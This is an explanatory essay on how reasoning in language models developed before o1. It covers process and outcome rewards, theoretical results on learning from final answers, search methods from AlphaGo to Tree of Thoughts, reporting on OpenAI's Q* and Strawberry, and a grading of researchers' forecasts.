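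This kind of padding doesn't increase the total reward for progress, because progress rewards add up to a fixed amount. If the chance of success starts at 0.5 and the solution ends correctly, the changes along the way must sum to 0.5, however many steps there are. Progress is technically called the advantage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) later proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that when the advantage under any policy is used as the step reward, the best policy under that reward is also the best under the original reward. They also constructed a problem in which rewarding values instead leads to a policy at least a third of a point worse, on a scale from 0 to 1.

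Measuring the model's own chance of success adds nothing, because a standard policy-gradient update already weights each step, on average, by its advantage. Setlur and colleagues therefore had a separate model, the prover, finish the solutions, and measured its chance of success instead. The prover can't distinguish good steps from bad if it is very weak or very strong, because it then fails or succeeds regardless of the step it continues from.

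One way to set the prover's strength is to let it make K attempts and keep the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose a good step raises q from 0.1 to 0.2. The measured progress is 0.10 for K = 1, 0.25 for K = 4 but only 0.03 for K = 32. In the team's search experiments, a prover with four attempts did best for most models.

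Setlur and colleagues added the progress reward to the outcome reward in reinforcement learning and trained Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Test accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training was about six times as sample-efficient. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both models, even though they soon overtook it during training. Progress rewards also raised pass@k, while the 2-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes alone did worse at 64 or more samples than it had before reinforcement learning. They attributed the gains to better exploration, since a useful step earns credit even when the solution later fails.

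These are the best results for step rewards in reinforcement learning from this period, though the models were small and had already learned from worked solutions. The work also moved further from the original case for supervising the process. Setlur and colleagues rejected the idea that a step reward should mainly measure correctness, because a model may need repetitive or even incorrect steps to find the answer. Stuhlmüller and Byun had wanted people to approve the method, but here a step was judged only by whether it made a correct answer more likely.

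### Is the final answer really a weak signal?

Jia and colleagues also tested the weak-signal argument mathematically. Their main theorem covers learning from a fixed collection of solutions, each labelled only with its total reward. This is like working out prices from shopping receipts that list the items but show only the total. One receipt is little help, but many receipts with overlapping items make it possible to predict the cost of a new basket well.

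The learner looks for step rewards whose sums best fit the recorded totals, using least squares. It then uses them to estimate how much reward some new policy would earn. The theorem states that, with high probability and up to a constant factor, the error in this estimate is at most

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded solutions, M is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all combinations of situation and step, of how often the combination occurs under the new policy to how often it occurs in the recorded data. An existing method that needs step rewards can then use the estimated ones. So learning from totals is no harder statistically than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow as a power of H.

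The result depends on several assumptions:

- One fixed policy generated all the solutions independently, before learning began.
- The total is the sum of fixed step rewards, and the true reward function is among the candidates.
- What happens next depends only on the current situation and the step taken.
- The data cover the relevant situations well enough that C is not too large.

The main difficulty for language models is coverage. Suppose a task has ten stages, each with one good and one bad choice, and the data come from someone choosing at random. A policy that always chooses well makes each good choice twice as often as it appears in the data, so C is 2. C stays this low only if different paths lead back to the same situations. When a language model writes, the situation is the whole text so far, so two solutions that have diverged never reach the same situation again. The last good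 choice then appears only at the end of one sequence, which the new policy produces 1,024 times as often as it appears in the data, so C is 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this happens with models that write token by token. The bound still holds, but it guarantees very little. Learning from step rewards has the same problem in the worst case, so the weak bound does not restore the case for them.

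The theorem is also narrower than the practical debate, because its step rewards are parts of the total reward. If the goal is just a correct answer, the true reward for every earlier step is zero, and the two kinds of data are identical. A human label that marks the first mistake adds information that the theorem does not cover.

Most importantly, the theorem assumes a fixed dataset, whereas in online reinforcement learning the model must find good solutions itself. Jia and colleagues left the online case open. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a method for that case that learns efficiently from total rewards under a coverage condition, but it also proves that the gap between total and per-step feedback can be exponential.

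The weak-signal argument therefore doesn't hold in general, but it does hold for problems the learner rarely solves. Its practical importance depends on the starting model. If a model succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, step rewards could greatly reduce the sampling it needs. R1-Zero could already solve some AIME problems when its training began, so its final-answer reward had correct solutions to reinforce.

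## 2023 to mid-2024: Search is expected to be the way to think longer

Process reward models score each step of a solution, and many researchers saw search as the natural use for these scores. A program would try several next steps, score them and continue from the best. Game-playing programs had reached superhuman strength this way, and they played far better with search than without it.

### Why AlphaGo was the model

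AlphaGo, a Go program from DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) measured how well AlphaGo Zero played with and without search, which means looking ahead at possible moves. Without search, its neural network played the move it rated most probable and reached 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. That was well below the 3,739 of the version that had beaten Lee. With search and five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185.

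Noam Brown, who later worked on o1 at OpenAI, had seen the same thing in poker. In a lecture to Stanford's CS25 course, Brown recalled training poker programs for up to two months on thousands of processors. In play, the programs acted almost instantly, while their human opponents stopped to think about hard decisions. Adding search cut the amount a program could lose to a perfect opponent by a factor of about seven. Brown estimated that matching this without search would take a model 100,000 times larger.

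The estimate for Go was similar. By Brown's rule of thumb, doubling both the model's size and its training adds about 120 Elo points. Closing a 2,000-point gap that way takes nearly 17 doublings, which is again a factor of about 100,000. Language models in 2023 answered almost at once, so a natural question was what they would gain from a few minutes of search.

But AlphaGo Zero had advantages that a language model lacks. It had perfect knowledge of the rules, so it could list the legal moves, work out the position after each one and score a finished game. Its network also produced a probability for each move and a good value estimate, which is a number for how likely the current player is to win from a given position.

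The program trained its network by playing against itself, using search to choose every move. Training then moved the network's value estimates towards the actual results and its move probabilities towards the search's choices. The improved network made the next round of search stronger. In the first three-day run, the program played 4.9 million games. Because the rules never changed and every game had a winner, it could produce as many correct labels as training required. Math-Shepherd used rollouts to try to get comparable estimates for steps in mathematics.

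### Monte Carlo tree search on a small problem

AlphaGo's method, Monte Carlo tree search, explores possible continuations a little at a time and uses the results so far to choose where to look next. The Game of 24 is small enough to show how it works. The player gets four numbers, here 4, 9, 10 and 13, and must make 24 with basic arithmetic, using each number once. Each move combines two numbers into one. One solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24.

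For every move it has considered, the program stores a prior probability P from the network, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the states it has reached through that move. It then repeats these steps, and each repetition is one simulation:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the original numbers, the program follows the move with the highest Q + U until it reaches a state it has not examined before.
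2. **Expansion.** It adds that state to the tree, along with the moves available from it.
3. **Evaluation.** The network estimates the chance of success from the new state. If the state is final, the rules give the result instead.
4. **Backup.** The program adds the new value to the average of every move on the path and raises their visit counts by one.

U is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had few visits. In AlphaGo Zero it is

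U = c × P × √(visits to all moves from this state) / (1 + N)

where c sets how much the program explores. Suppose that c is 1 and the network proposes only two opening moves: 4 + 9 = 13, with a prior of 0.6, and 13 − 9 = 4, with a prior of 0.4. Before any visits all scores are zero, and the program breaks the tie in favour of the higher prior. With invented values, the first four simulations could go like this:

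| Simulation | Moves followed | Numbers left | Value | Record of the opening move after backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 9 | 10, 13, 13 | 0.05 | 1 visit, average 0.05 |
| 2 | 13 − 9 | 4, 4, 10 | 0.60 | 1 visit, average 0.60 |
| 3 | 13 − 9, 10 − 4 | 4, 6 | 0.90 | 2 visits, average 0.75 |
| 4 | 13 − 9, 10 − 4, 4 × 6 | 24 | 1 | 3 visits, average 0.83 |

After the first simulation, 4 + 9 scores 0.05 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.35 and 13 − 9 scores 0 + 0.4 × 1/1 = 0.40, so the program switches to 13 − 9. This is the right choice because 4 + 9 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. A model that committed to 4 + 9, its most probable first move, would have failed.

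The search depends heavily on the evaluation. If the network had given the dead end a value of 0.9, 4 + 9 would have scored 1.20, and the program would have explored it further. More simulations can correct such an error, but each one uses compute.

The puzzle also suits search unusually well, because it has at most 36 opening moves and a program can check whether the result is 24. In a competition problem, the next step can be almost any sentence, no fixed rules define a legal step, and there is no answer key at test time. DeepSeek later tried tree search for R1 and failed.

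### Voting among finished answers

The simplest way to use more compute on a question was a majority vote over sampled answers, which needed neither a tree nor a value estimate. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, a set of Google's PaLM models trained further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Voting over 64 samples per problem raised the largest Minerva model's score on MATH from 33.6% to 50.3%. The paper's explanation was that wrong answers tend to split the vote, because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but few ways to get it right.

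The gains soon levelled off. On MATH, 64 samples were enough to reach 97% of the accuracy that voting achieved with a large number of samples, and on GSM8K 16 were enough. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves why this happens. Each answer has a fixed probability under the model, and as samples accumulate, the chance that the vote picks anything other than the most probable answer shrinks exponentially. If that answer is wrong, more sampling makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

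Minerva often generated correct answers that lost the vote. The version with 62 billion parameters scored 43.4% with a vote among 256 samples, but at least one of the 256 had the right answer for 84.5% of the problems. Some of those answers were correct by luck, but after checking solutions by hand, Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that more than 68% of the problems had at least one properly solved sample. Choosing perfectly among the samples would therefore have added about 25 points without changing the model.

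Voting has nevertheless remained a baseline. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) compares newer methods on open reasoning models with a vote among 16 responses.

### Tree of Thoughts

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, built a search around GPT-4 without training it. They tested it on 100 relatively hard Games of 24. At each step, a program asked GPT-4 to propose next equations, then asked it three times to rate the chance of making 24 from each resulting set of numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program kept the five best sets and repeated this until one number was left. This is breadth-first search, which is simpler than Monte Carlo tree search because it advances all the surviving candidates one level at a time and never goes back.

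| Method, all with GPT-4 | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Answer without working | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Majority vote among 100 chains of thought | 9.0% |
| At least one of 100 chains of thought correct | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one candidate per step | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five candidates per step | 74% |

The tree search generated about 5,500 tokens per game, fewer than the 6,700 in 100 chains of thought, so the improvement did not come from generating more text. About 60% of the chains had already failed after their first equation, and a search that discards bad first steps helps a great deal on a problem like that.

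Tree search helped much less on ordinary mathematics. A simplified version, in which GPT-4 voted on five strategies and then on five solutions, raised accuracy on 100 GSM8K questions from 86% to 90%. Yao and colleagues expected little improvement there because GPT-4 was already good at such questions. They recommended tree search for tasks where a chain of thought works poorly, and reported that the search could need 5 to 100 times as many tokens.

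In this game, proposing good steps mattered more than judging them well. The weaker GPT-3.5 solved 19% of the games when it did both jobs. The score rose to 64% when GPT-4 proposed steps and GPT-3.5 judged them, but only to 31% when the roles were swapped.

GPT-4's judgement caused more trouble in small crosswords, where the program filled in one word at a time and backed up when GPT-4 judged a remaining clue impossible. The search raised the share of correct words from 15.6% to 60%, but only to 20% without backtracking. GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct boards because it treated a rare word as an error. For example, it treated "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda". When the team turned off this pruning, results got worse overall, but the program found solutions to three puzzles it had missed before.

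### More samples, or better use of them

By mid-2024 researchers were measuring test-time compute more systematically. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew more samples and tracked coverage, their name for pass@k. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one sample. With 250 samples, it produced at least one working fix for 56%. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%.

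Coverage often rose by roughly equal amounts each time the number of samples was multiplied by the same factor. The team modelled it with an exponentiated power law, which for k samples has the form

coverage = exp(−a × k^(−b))

with a and b fitted to the data. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench results passes through about 16%, 32%, 50% and 65% at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 samples. For code and formal proofs, where a program can verify each attempt, these gains count in full. For an ordinary mathematics question, someone still has to find the correct answer among the samples, as with Minerva.

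In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of using a fixed amount of test-time compute: searching for good solutions with a process reward model, and having the model revise its own answer several times in a row. Revision suits an attempt that is nearly right, while a mistaken approach calls for trying others, so the best method should depend on the problem. They found that it depended critically on the problem's difficulty. Choosing the method for each prompt made test-time compute more than four times as efficient as sampling many answers and reranking them.

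They also compared a smaller model given extra thinking with a larger model, using the same total compute for both. The smaller model could outperform one 14 times its size on problems it could already solve some of the time without the extra thinking. Training that rewards only correct answers also depends on the model already solving a problem some of the time.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best strategy also depends on the language model and the process reward model that guides it. With the right combination, a model with 1 billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems. The results are impressive, but search needed a lot of tuning to achieve them. AlphaGo Zero's network trained on games from its own search, so its value estimates improved along with its play, whereas a process reward model trained for one language model may be a poor fit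 for another.

Some researchers also tried to copy AlphaGo Zero's training loop. *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) used tree search guided by process rewards to collect solutions and step values, partly to keep wrong reasoning out of the training data. It then trained both the solving model and the reward model on what the search found.

### Q* and Strawberry

News reports about OpenAI strengthened the expectation that search would be the next advance, although they contained very little about search. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) described a project called Q*. An anonymous source said that the new model, "given vast computing resources", could solve certain math problems at a grade-school level. Reuters could not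 verify this and had not seen the letter in which researchers reportedly warned the board. IBTimes UK's _OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q*_ (2023) reported that a source told The Verge the board never received such a letter.

The technology news site The Information separately reported that the model could solve mathematical problems it had not seen before, according to Palazzolo's summary in *Why OpenAI’s Breakthrough Isn’t a Harbinger for Humanity-Ending AGI*. Neither account explained how Q* worked.

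Outsiders tried to guess what Q* was from its name. In reinforcement learning, a Q-value is the reward a system can expect after taking an action, and A* is an algorithm for finding a path through a graph. Lambert (2023), in _The Q* hypothesis_, combined these ideas with recent papers and proposed that OpenAI was generating trees of reasoning steps, scoring each step with a process reward model and training on the results. If so, the "vast computing resources" went into having AI models label the steps. Lambert acknowledged that the name might refer only to the value function of an optimal policy, which involves no search. _Possible OpenAI’s Q* breakthrough and DeepMind’s AlphaGo-type systems plus LLMs_, a forum post, repeated a guess that Q* might be AlphaGo-style tree search and said that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had similar plans for Google's Gemini.

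The guess was reasonable because OpenAI had published a strong process reward model six months earlier, Tree of Thoughts was new, and AlphaGo had shown what combining learned evaluation with search might achieve. But the only evidence for search was the name and other people's papers.

In July 2024, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* reported that Strawberry was the new name for Q*. A source said it involved a specialized form of post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and resembled STaR, the 2022 method that repeatedly fine-tuned a model on its own correct solutions. An internal document described the aim, which was for models to "plan ahead" and carry out research on the web, but did not explain how Strawberry worked.

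The only published method that the source named therefore trains on checked answers and uses no search tree. But the phrase "plan ahead" and Noam Brown's presence at OpenAI were easier to connect with AlphaGo. In May 2024, Brown gave a lecture, *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI*, on the key role of search and planning algorithms in games and their possible uses in other machine-learning models.

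### Search outside the model and search inside the text

Brown used "search" more broadly than many listeners may have realized. In the Stanford lecture, the important thing was getting better results by using more computation when making a decision. Brown said that nobody yet had a general way to do this, since Monte Carlo tree search was limited to certain domains, and that a chain of thought was already doing "something similar to search".

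In Tree of Thoughts, an ordinary program runs the search. It stores the candidates, calls the language model to propose or evaluate steps, and selects which candidates to continue. A model can also explore alternatives within a single chain of thought. On the same puzzle, it might write that 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10, calculate that adding these gives only 18, then go back and try 10 − 4 = 6, which gives 4 × 6 = 24. By predicting one token at a time, it has proposed a step, evaluated the result and returned to an earlier state.

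An outside program keeps exact records, can explore branches in parallel and can force the model to consider moves it would otherwise neglect. But people have to decide in advance what counts as a step, how to score it and when to stop. In a chain of thought, the model makes those decisions as it writes, and its failed attempts remain in the text, so it can use them later in the same answer. However, it may not notice a mistake or try the right alternative.

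The two also differ in how they can be trained. A decision to turn back is part of the text, so a reward for the final answer can make such decisions more likely without a separate value estimate. In a December 2024 Interconnects post, *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, Lambert points out that reinforcement learning is a kind of search for behaviour that earns reward. He also calls AlphaZero-style search for language "very tricky", because it is unclear how a model could reliably produce one step at a time while branching and getting each branch checked.

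In 2023 few published results suggested that a model would learn to search in its own text. Yao and colleagues wrote that chain-of-thought prompting lacked any mechanism for changing decisions or backtracking, which fairly described the short, tidy solutions that models then produced. Hunter Lightman, who had led OpenAI's work on process rewards, had expected never to see a language model backtrack, because such models just predict one token after another. He recalled this after o1's release in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

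## Before September 2024: Who expected the result, and why

Several people expected language models to gain a lot from longer thinking, and a few expected reinforcement learning to produce that gain. But none of the forecasters discussed here predicted claim (c), that rewarding the final answer would be enough. Claim (d), that self-correcting reasoning arises by itself, surprised some of the people who built o1, though two public statements in mid-2024 came close to predicting it.

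For most of what OpenAI's researchers expected, the only source is interviews they gave after o1 had succeeded, and people tend to remember being more confident in a success than they were. Their admissions of doubt are more credible, because they had little to gain from making them. Statements published before o1 aren't distorted by hindsight, but two of the three main public forecasters worked at OpenAI or had worked there, so they may have known about its results.

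### What OpenAI's researchers remember

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, gives the earliest date. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he recalled that the company was starting to experiment with test-time compute in 2020, just after training GPT-3, and began developing the idea of reasoning in earnest in 2021. He argued that a model trained on the web sees very few real chains of thought to imitate, because people publish their finished work but keep most of the thinking behind it in their heads. The model therefore "had to figure it out for itself". This is a good argument for claim (b), that reinforcement learning is the way to get the gain, but it doesn't establish what to reward.

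In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview with Noam Brown, the hosts brought up a rumour, which they called unconfirmed, that Ilya Sutskever had explored test-time compute in 2021 through a project called GPT-Zero. Sutskever was an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time. Brown did not confirm the project's name, but said that Sutskever and others had been working on reinforcement learning then and had some success.

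Brown learned about that work only later. In late 2021, before Brown joined OpenAI, Sutskever asked him how far away he thought artificial general intelligence was. Brown said it was quite far. In poker, Diplomacy and the card game Hanabi, he had found that letting a program think before acting improved its play as much as making its model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. Language models could handle almost any subject but answered instantly, and nobody had a way to make them think longer that worked across as many subjects. Brown argued that without such a method, developers would run out of money before larger models reached superintelligence, and that finding one looked like a big open research question.

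Sutskever agreed that language models needed something of the kind, but suggested that "maybe it's not that hard". Brown now says he was wrong about how long it would take. Both men accepted claim (a), that models can gain from longer thinking, almost three years before o1, and disagreed only about the difficulty. Sutskever had long been optimistic about obstacles in general. In an interview reposted by AIPressRoom, he said he believed in OpenAI's early days that "one doesn't bet against deep learning", because researchers always find a way around them within six months or a year. That was a reason to keep working on reasoning, but not to prefer any particular method.

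According to Brown, the evidence at OpenAI built up gradually, and he considered it conclusive around October or November 2023. Before then, many of his colleagues had valued reasoning and reinforcement learning mainly as a way to learn more from limited data, and had thought less about spending more compute on each question. Afterwards they disagreed about how much the early results meant and whether the approach would generalize. The argument was partly about resources, since any compute for the new approach had to come from other projects. Brown told Latent Space that one colleague left for a competitor before o1's release, thinking that OpenAI was overestimating the work's importance. The colleague reconsidered only after seeing the competitor change its whole research agenda in response to o1.

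Someone who had seen early results from inside the company still underrated them, which is evidence that the result was hard to foresee.

### Doubts within the o1 team

In a Sequoia Capital interview with three members of the o1 team, recorded after the model's release, Ilge Akkaya said the reasoning approach was "definitely not obvious" to her for a long time. She had joined OpenAI believing that robotics was the way to general intelligence. Hunter Lightman said he was less convinced than Brown at first. He had spent most of his two and a half years at the company trying to make models better at mathematics, and his team had built several specialized systems for it.

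Lightman changed his mind after a model trained with the new method scored higher on mathematics tests than all of those systems. He read its chains of thought and found that when it got stuck, it wrote that something was wrong, stepped back and looked for another way. This convinced him, because he had doubted that a next-token predictor would ever backtrack. His earlier doubt matters because he had led OpenAI's work on process rewards and had read a great deal of model-written mathematics.

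Brown had more faith in longer thinking, but his account of claim (d) is similar. The team discussed at length how to get models to notice mistakes and try different approaches. Eventually they decided to simply let the model think for longer, "at least as a baseline", meaning a plain version to compare better ideas against. Backtracking and self-correction then appeared "almost emergently". The team would have had less reason to discuss how to build in these behaviors if anyone had confidently expected them to appear this way.

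Brown's belief in claim (a) is better documented than most of these recollections. Lightman recalled that their early one-on-one meetings were all about test-time compute, and that Brown kept asking why they didn't let the model think for longer. The model improved each time they did. In his May 2024 lecture on planning, Brown made the same case publicly, but did not predict that the method would be reinforcement learning on a plain chain of thought.

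### John Schulman, May 2024

The most useful public statement from OpenAI came from John Schulman, four months before o1. He was a co-founder, led the post-training team and had helped invent PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that several of the early experiments used. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Patel asked him which of two publicly known ideas would make models good at reasoning, having them try many trains of thought during training and learn to follow those that lead to the correct answer, or having them use a lot of compute to talk to themselves after deployment.

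Schulman expected the best results from combining the two ideas in Patel's question. He defined reasoning tasks as those that require step-by-step computation at test time, but he also expected "to gain a lot from doing practice at training time". He therefore stated (a) clearly and (b) fairly clearly. Patel's first idea was close to answer-based training, so by then an informed interviewer considered it one of the two main candidates.

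Earlier in the interview, Schulman predicted that training on long tasks, such as whole coding projects, would make models much better "whether you're supervising the final output or supervising it at each step". He expected almost any such training to help because models had had so little practice at long tasks. He did not say that an outcome reward would be enough, and he took no side in the dispute over whether to reward each step.

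Schulman came closer than most to predicting claim (d). He expected better models to get better at recovering from errors, and to need little training data to learn how. He reasoned that a large training set contains a bit of everything, including a few examples of recovering from a mistake, and that a model that generalizes well could apply those examples to new situations. He thought a strong enough model "might just do the right thing" with no extra training.

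He had seen similar generalization in ChatGPT. Early versions would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi. The team added around 30 examples, as he remembered it, in which the model explained that it couldn't do such things. The model then stopped claiming other abilities that the examples did not cover. Likewise, models fine-tuned only in English behaved sensibly in Spanish.

This plausibly explains how self-correction could appear without anyone teaching it. The base model was already trained on text in which people correct themselves, so it only has to do the same at the right time. But Schulman expected the ability to come from better models and a small amount of data, and did not connect it with rewards for correct answers.

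He was also unsure that scaling would be smooth. Asked whether each step up in task length would require ten times more compute, he said he wouldn't expect a "really clean scaling law" without a carefully designed experiment, and that there might be sudden jumps. OpenAI's later plots for o1 were smooth, but they don't show that he was wrong, because they showed accuracy on one exam as compute increased, not how much compute longer tasks required.

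The main reason for caution about Schulman's interview is that, by Brown's account, OpenAI's internal evidence had been conclusive for about six months when he spoke, so he may have been describing results he already knew about. The interview does show what a senior OpenAI researcher was willing to say before o1.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner, June 2024

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, gave the most specific public forecast of what o1 would be like. The book-length essay predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027, partly by listing ways in which existing models failed to use abilities they already had. One was that they mostly did not think before answering. He estimated that GPT-4 could use only a few hundred tokens of reasoning before it lost its way, and translated longer chains of thought into human working time, at 100 tokens a minute:

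| Tokens of reasoning | Equivalent human effort |
|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes |
| Thousands | Half an hour |
| Tens of thousands | Half a working day |
| Hundreds of thousands | A working week |
| Millions | Several months |

At that rate, the 8,793 tokens that DeepSeek-R1 later used on an average competition problem come to about an hour and a half.

Aschenbrenner then suggested that "perhaps a small amount of RL" would get models further down the table by helping them learn to correct their errors, make plans and search over possible solutions. He imagined that a model might write, "hm, that doesn't look right, let me double check that". He thought models already had most of the raw ability and needed only a few extra skills to put it together. Like McGrew, he noted that the internet contains very little text recording people's complete thinking on a long project, so models would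 need a new kind of training to learn to think this way.

Aschenbrenner based his estimate of the benefit on a 2021 study by Jones of the board game Hex. A smaller Hex program could match a larger one if it had more time to think. Using about 16 times more compute at test time improved play about as much as using 10 times more in training. Aschenbrenner roughly estimated that if a similar relationship held for language models, 10,000 times more thinking might help as much as about 1,000 times more training, which he compared to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Results from one board game are weak evidence of how well language models would do.

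Aschenbrenner also wrote in the essay that developers were running out of good text to train on. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and a large archive of the web held only 30 trillion after one simple attempt to remove duplicates. He compared the usual training to skimming a difficult mathematics textbook. People learn from such a book by reading slowly, attempting the practice problems, failing, getting feedback and trying again until they get one right. He expected companies to find a way for models to learn similarly.

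This comes closest to claim (c) among the public forecasts, because practice problems usually come with answers. But the essay did not say that checking answers would be enough. Its analogy also included talking to fellow students and thinking over each page, and it grouped reinforcement learning with synthetic data and self-play as possible solutions.

In a later scorecard, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach calls the essay's general forecasting framework "unusually well calibrated". Of the four claims, Aschenbrenner got (a) right, suggested (b) and described the self-correcting style in (d). He had worked at OpenAI, so his forecast, like Schulman's, may have been influenced by the company's internal results.

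### Aidan McLaughlin and the case for search

Aidan McLaughlin based his argument for claim (a) on computer chess. His *AI Search* (2024) describes Leela Chess Zero, a program he had worked on, which learned chess by playing against itself. In 2019 Leela beat Stockfish, a long-dominant program whose chess knowledge was largely hand-written. The Leela team had found that larger networks played better, so they trained the largest they could for the next world championship, but lost to Stockfish. McLaughlin attributed the loss to Stockfish's better search. He argued that giving language models search, which he defined as "the ability to think for longer", could matter more than making them bigger.

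*Search vs Training*, a companion note, equates 10 times more training with 15 times more search, almost the same rate Aschenbrenner took from Hex. It concedes that larger models may be more efficient in general. The advantage of search is that a developer can let an existing model think longer today instead of waiting for a bigger one.

We can't be sure exactly how the essay read before o1, because the online version contains a screenshot from November 2024. Gwern's *'RL scaling' directory* lists it under 2024, and McLaughlin wrote after o1's release that the model proved what he had predicted "earlier this year". He said he had predicted that models could think for longer instead of growing bigger, which is claim (a). In the same post he called reinforcement learning unsuitable for open-ended thought without clear feedback, so he was not claiming to have predicted that (b) would succeed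 in general.

The essay's main lesson was the value of a better search algorithm, but McLaughlin also recalled that Leela's larger networks seemed to look several moves ahead without any search program. A reader in 2024 could have taken this as a sign that a network might learn to search within its own computation.

A forum post, *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, also made a case for (a) that didn't depend on games. It pointed out that a model has less to compute at each step if it produces a more incremental sequence. Writing 17 × 24 as 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4 turns one hard prediction into several easy ones. This explains why a chain of thought can help, but not how to train a model to write a good one.

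### Predictions that it would fail

Clear, dated predictions that answer-only training would fail are hard to find. The closest came from Havrilla and colleagues, who concluded in 2024 that further progress would need new techniques for exploration. DeepSeek's later method used no technique of the kind they seemed to mean, so its result went against their conclusion. But they were describing small models on easy problems, and their conclusion was a reasonable reading of the data for those models.

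Other scepticism was less specific. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Brown recalled that many researchers had lost faith in reinforcement learning after GPT-3 achieved so much without it. Supporters of process supervision mostly argued that rewarding results was unsafe or inefficient, and they could have believed this while still expecting it to work. In August 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) challenged the forecast in Aschenbrenner's essay that general intelligence would arrive by 2027. A reader could reject that forecast and still accept all four claims about reasoning.

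### Grading the expectations

The table grades each person or group on what they expected before o1. A dash means there is no clear evidence of a view.

| Who | (a) Longer thinking helps | (b) Reinforcement learning is the way | (c) The final answer is enough | (d) Self-correction arises untaught | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Expected it | Probably expected it | – | – | Brown's recollection, 2025 |
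| McGrew | Expected it | Expected it | – | Partly: the model must find its own way to think | Recollection, 2025 |
| Brown | Expected it, but not soon | – | – | Apparently surprised | Lecture, May 2024, for (a); recollections for the rest |
| Lightman | Less convinced than Brown | Not convinced at first | Favoured step labels for ranking solutions | Doubted it | Paper, 2023, for (c); recollection, 2024, for the rest |
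| Akkaya | Not convinced at first | Not convinced at first | – | – | Recollection, 2024 |
| Schulman | Expected it | Expected it | Neutral | Partly: expected error recovery from little data | Interview, May 2024 |
| Aschenbrenner | Expected it | Thought it might work | – | Close: expected it from a little reinforcement learning | Essay, June 2024 |
| McLaughlin | Expected it | Favoured search | – | – | Essay, 2024, possibly edited later |
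| Havrilla and colleagues | – | Had tried it, with small gains | Doubted it for existing methods | – | Paper, 2024 |

The (d) column covers only the self-correction half of the claim. The closest thing to a public forecast of the other half, smooth scaling, is Aschenbrenner's use of the Hex result, which covers only test-time compute.

Column (a) has many correct expectations and column (c) has none, partly because of the questions people were asking. Brown, Aschenbrenner and McLaughlin were mainly interested in how much models would gain from more thinking, and they could argue about that without choosing a reward.

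### Did anyone have good grounds for claim (c)?

The forecasters relied mainly on four kinds of evidence. Each gave some support to (a) or (b), but none was enough to establish (c).

**Games.** AlphaGo Zero is the best precedent for part of (c), because nobody labelled its moves as good or bad and the only outside feedback was who won. But tree search was an essential part of its training. Someone reasoning from AlphaGo Zero could have concluded that step labels were unnecessary, which is half of (c), but also that search was necessary. In Aschenbrenner's summary of the original AlphaGo, which left out search, the program first imitated experts and then improved by playing itself millions of times. That description is closer to DeepSeek's method than most comparisons with AlphaGo were. He called finding an equivalent of the second stage for language models a key research problem, but did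 not say what the equivalent would be.

**Faith in simple methods that scale.** Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the usual source for this view. In the passage quoted in Stanford CS224R's *RL for LLMs Reasoning* (2026), Sutton argues that general methods that use more computation win in the end, and names search and learning as the two that seem to scale without limit. This argument supports tree search as much as reinforcement learning, and McLaughlin used it to argue for search in a piece subtitled *The Bitter-er Lesson*. Aschenbrenner observed that in deep learning, after many failed projects, "some version of the obvious and simple thing just works". An answer check is about as simple as a reward can be, so this rule of thumb favours (c). But it also favours any other simple idea, and it can't show in advance which will work.

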